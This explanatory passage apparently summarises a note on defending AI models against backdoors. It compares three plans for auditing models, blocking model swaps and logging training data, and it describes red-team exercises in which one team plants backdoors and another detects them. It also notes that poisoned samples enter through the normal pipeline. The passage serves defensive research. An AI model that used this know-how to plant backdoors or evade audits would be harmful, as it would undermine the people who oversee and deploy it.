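| A | It audits finished models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | About 40% |
| B | It does the same, but without the record of training data | About 55% |
| C | It only audits finished models | About 5% |

According to the note, leading companies are probably at Plan C. It assigns the least research to this plan because an attacker could replace the deployed model, which is a problem for ordinary computer security. It assigns the most to Plan B because the risk is higher than under Plan A and companies are likely to be at Plan B if very capable AI arrives within a few years. In the long run, the note favours Plan A.

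Forethought recommends that one team plant backdoors while another tries to remove or detect them. When the attackers succeed, the defenders improve their methods against that attack, and the attackers try again. Many defences look strong until someone designs an attack specifically to defeat them, as Yang and colleagues did against blurring.

The tamper-proof record in Plan A is mainly meant to stop an attacker from adding unlogged training data. Poisoned samples from an outsider arrive through the normal pipeline, so the record would include them like any other document. It would still help against data injection, because auditors who suspect a backdoor could search everything the model trained on.
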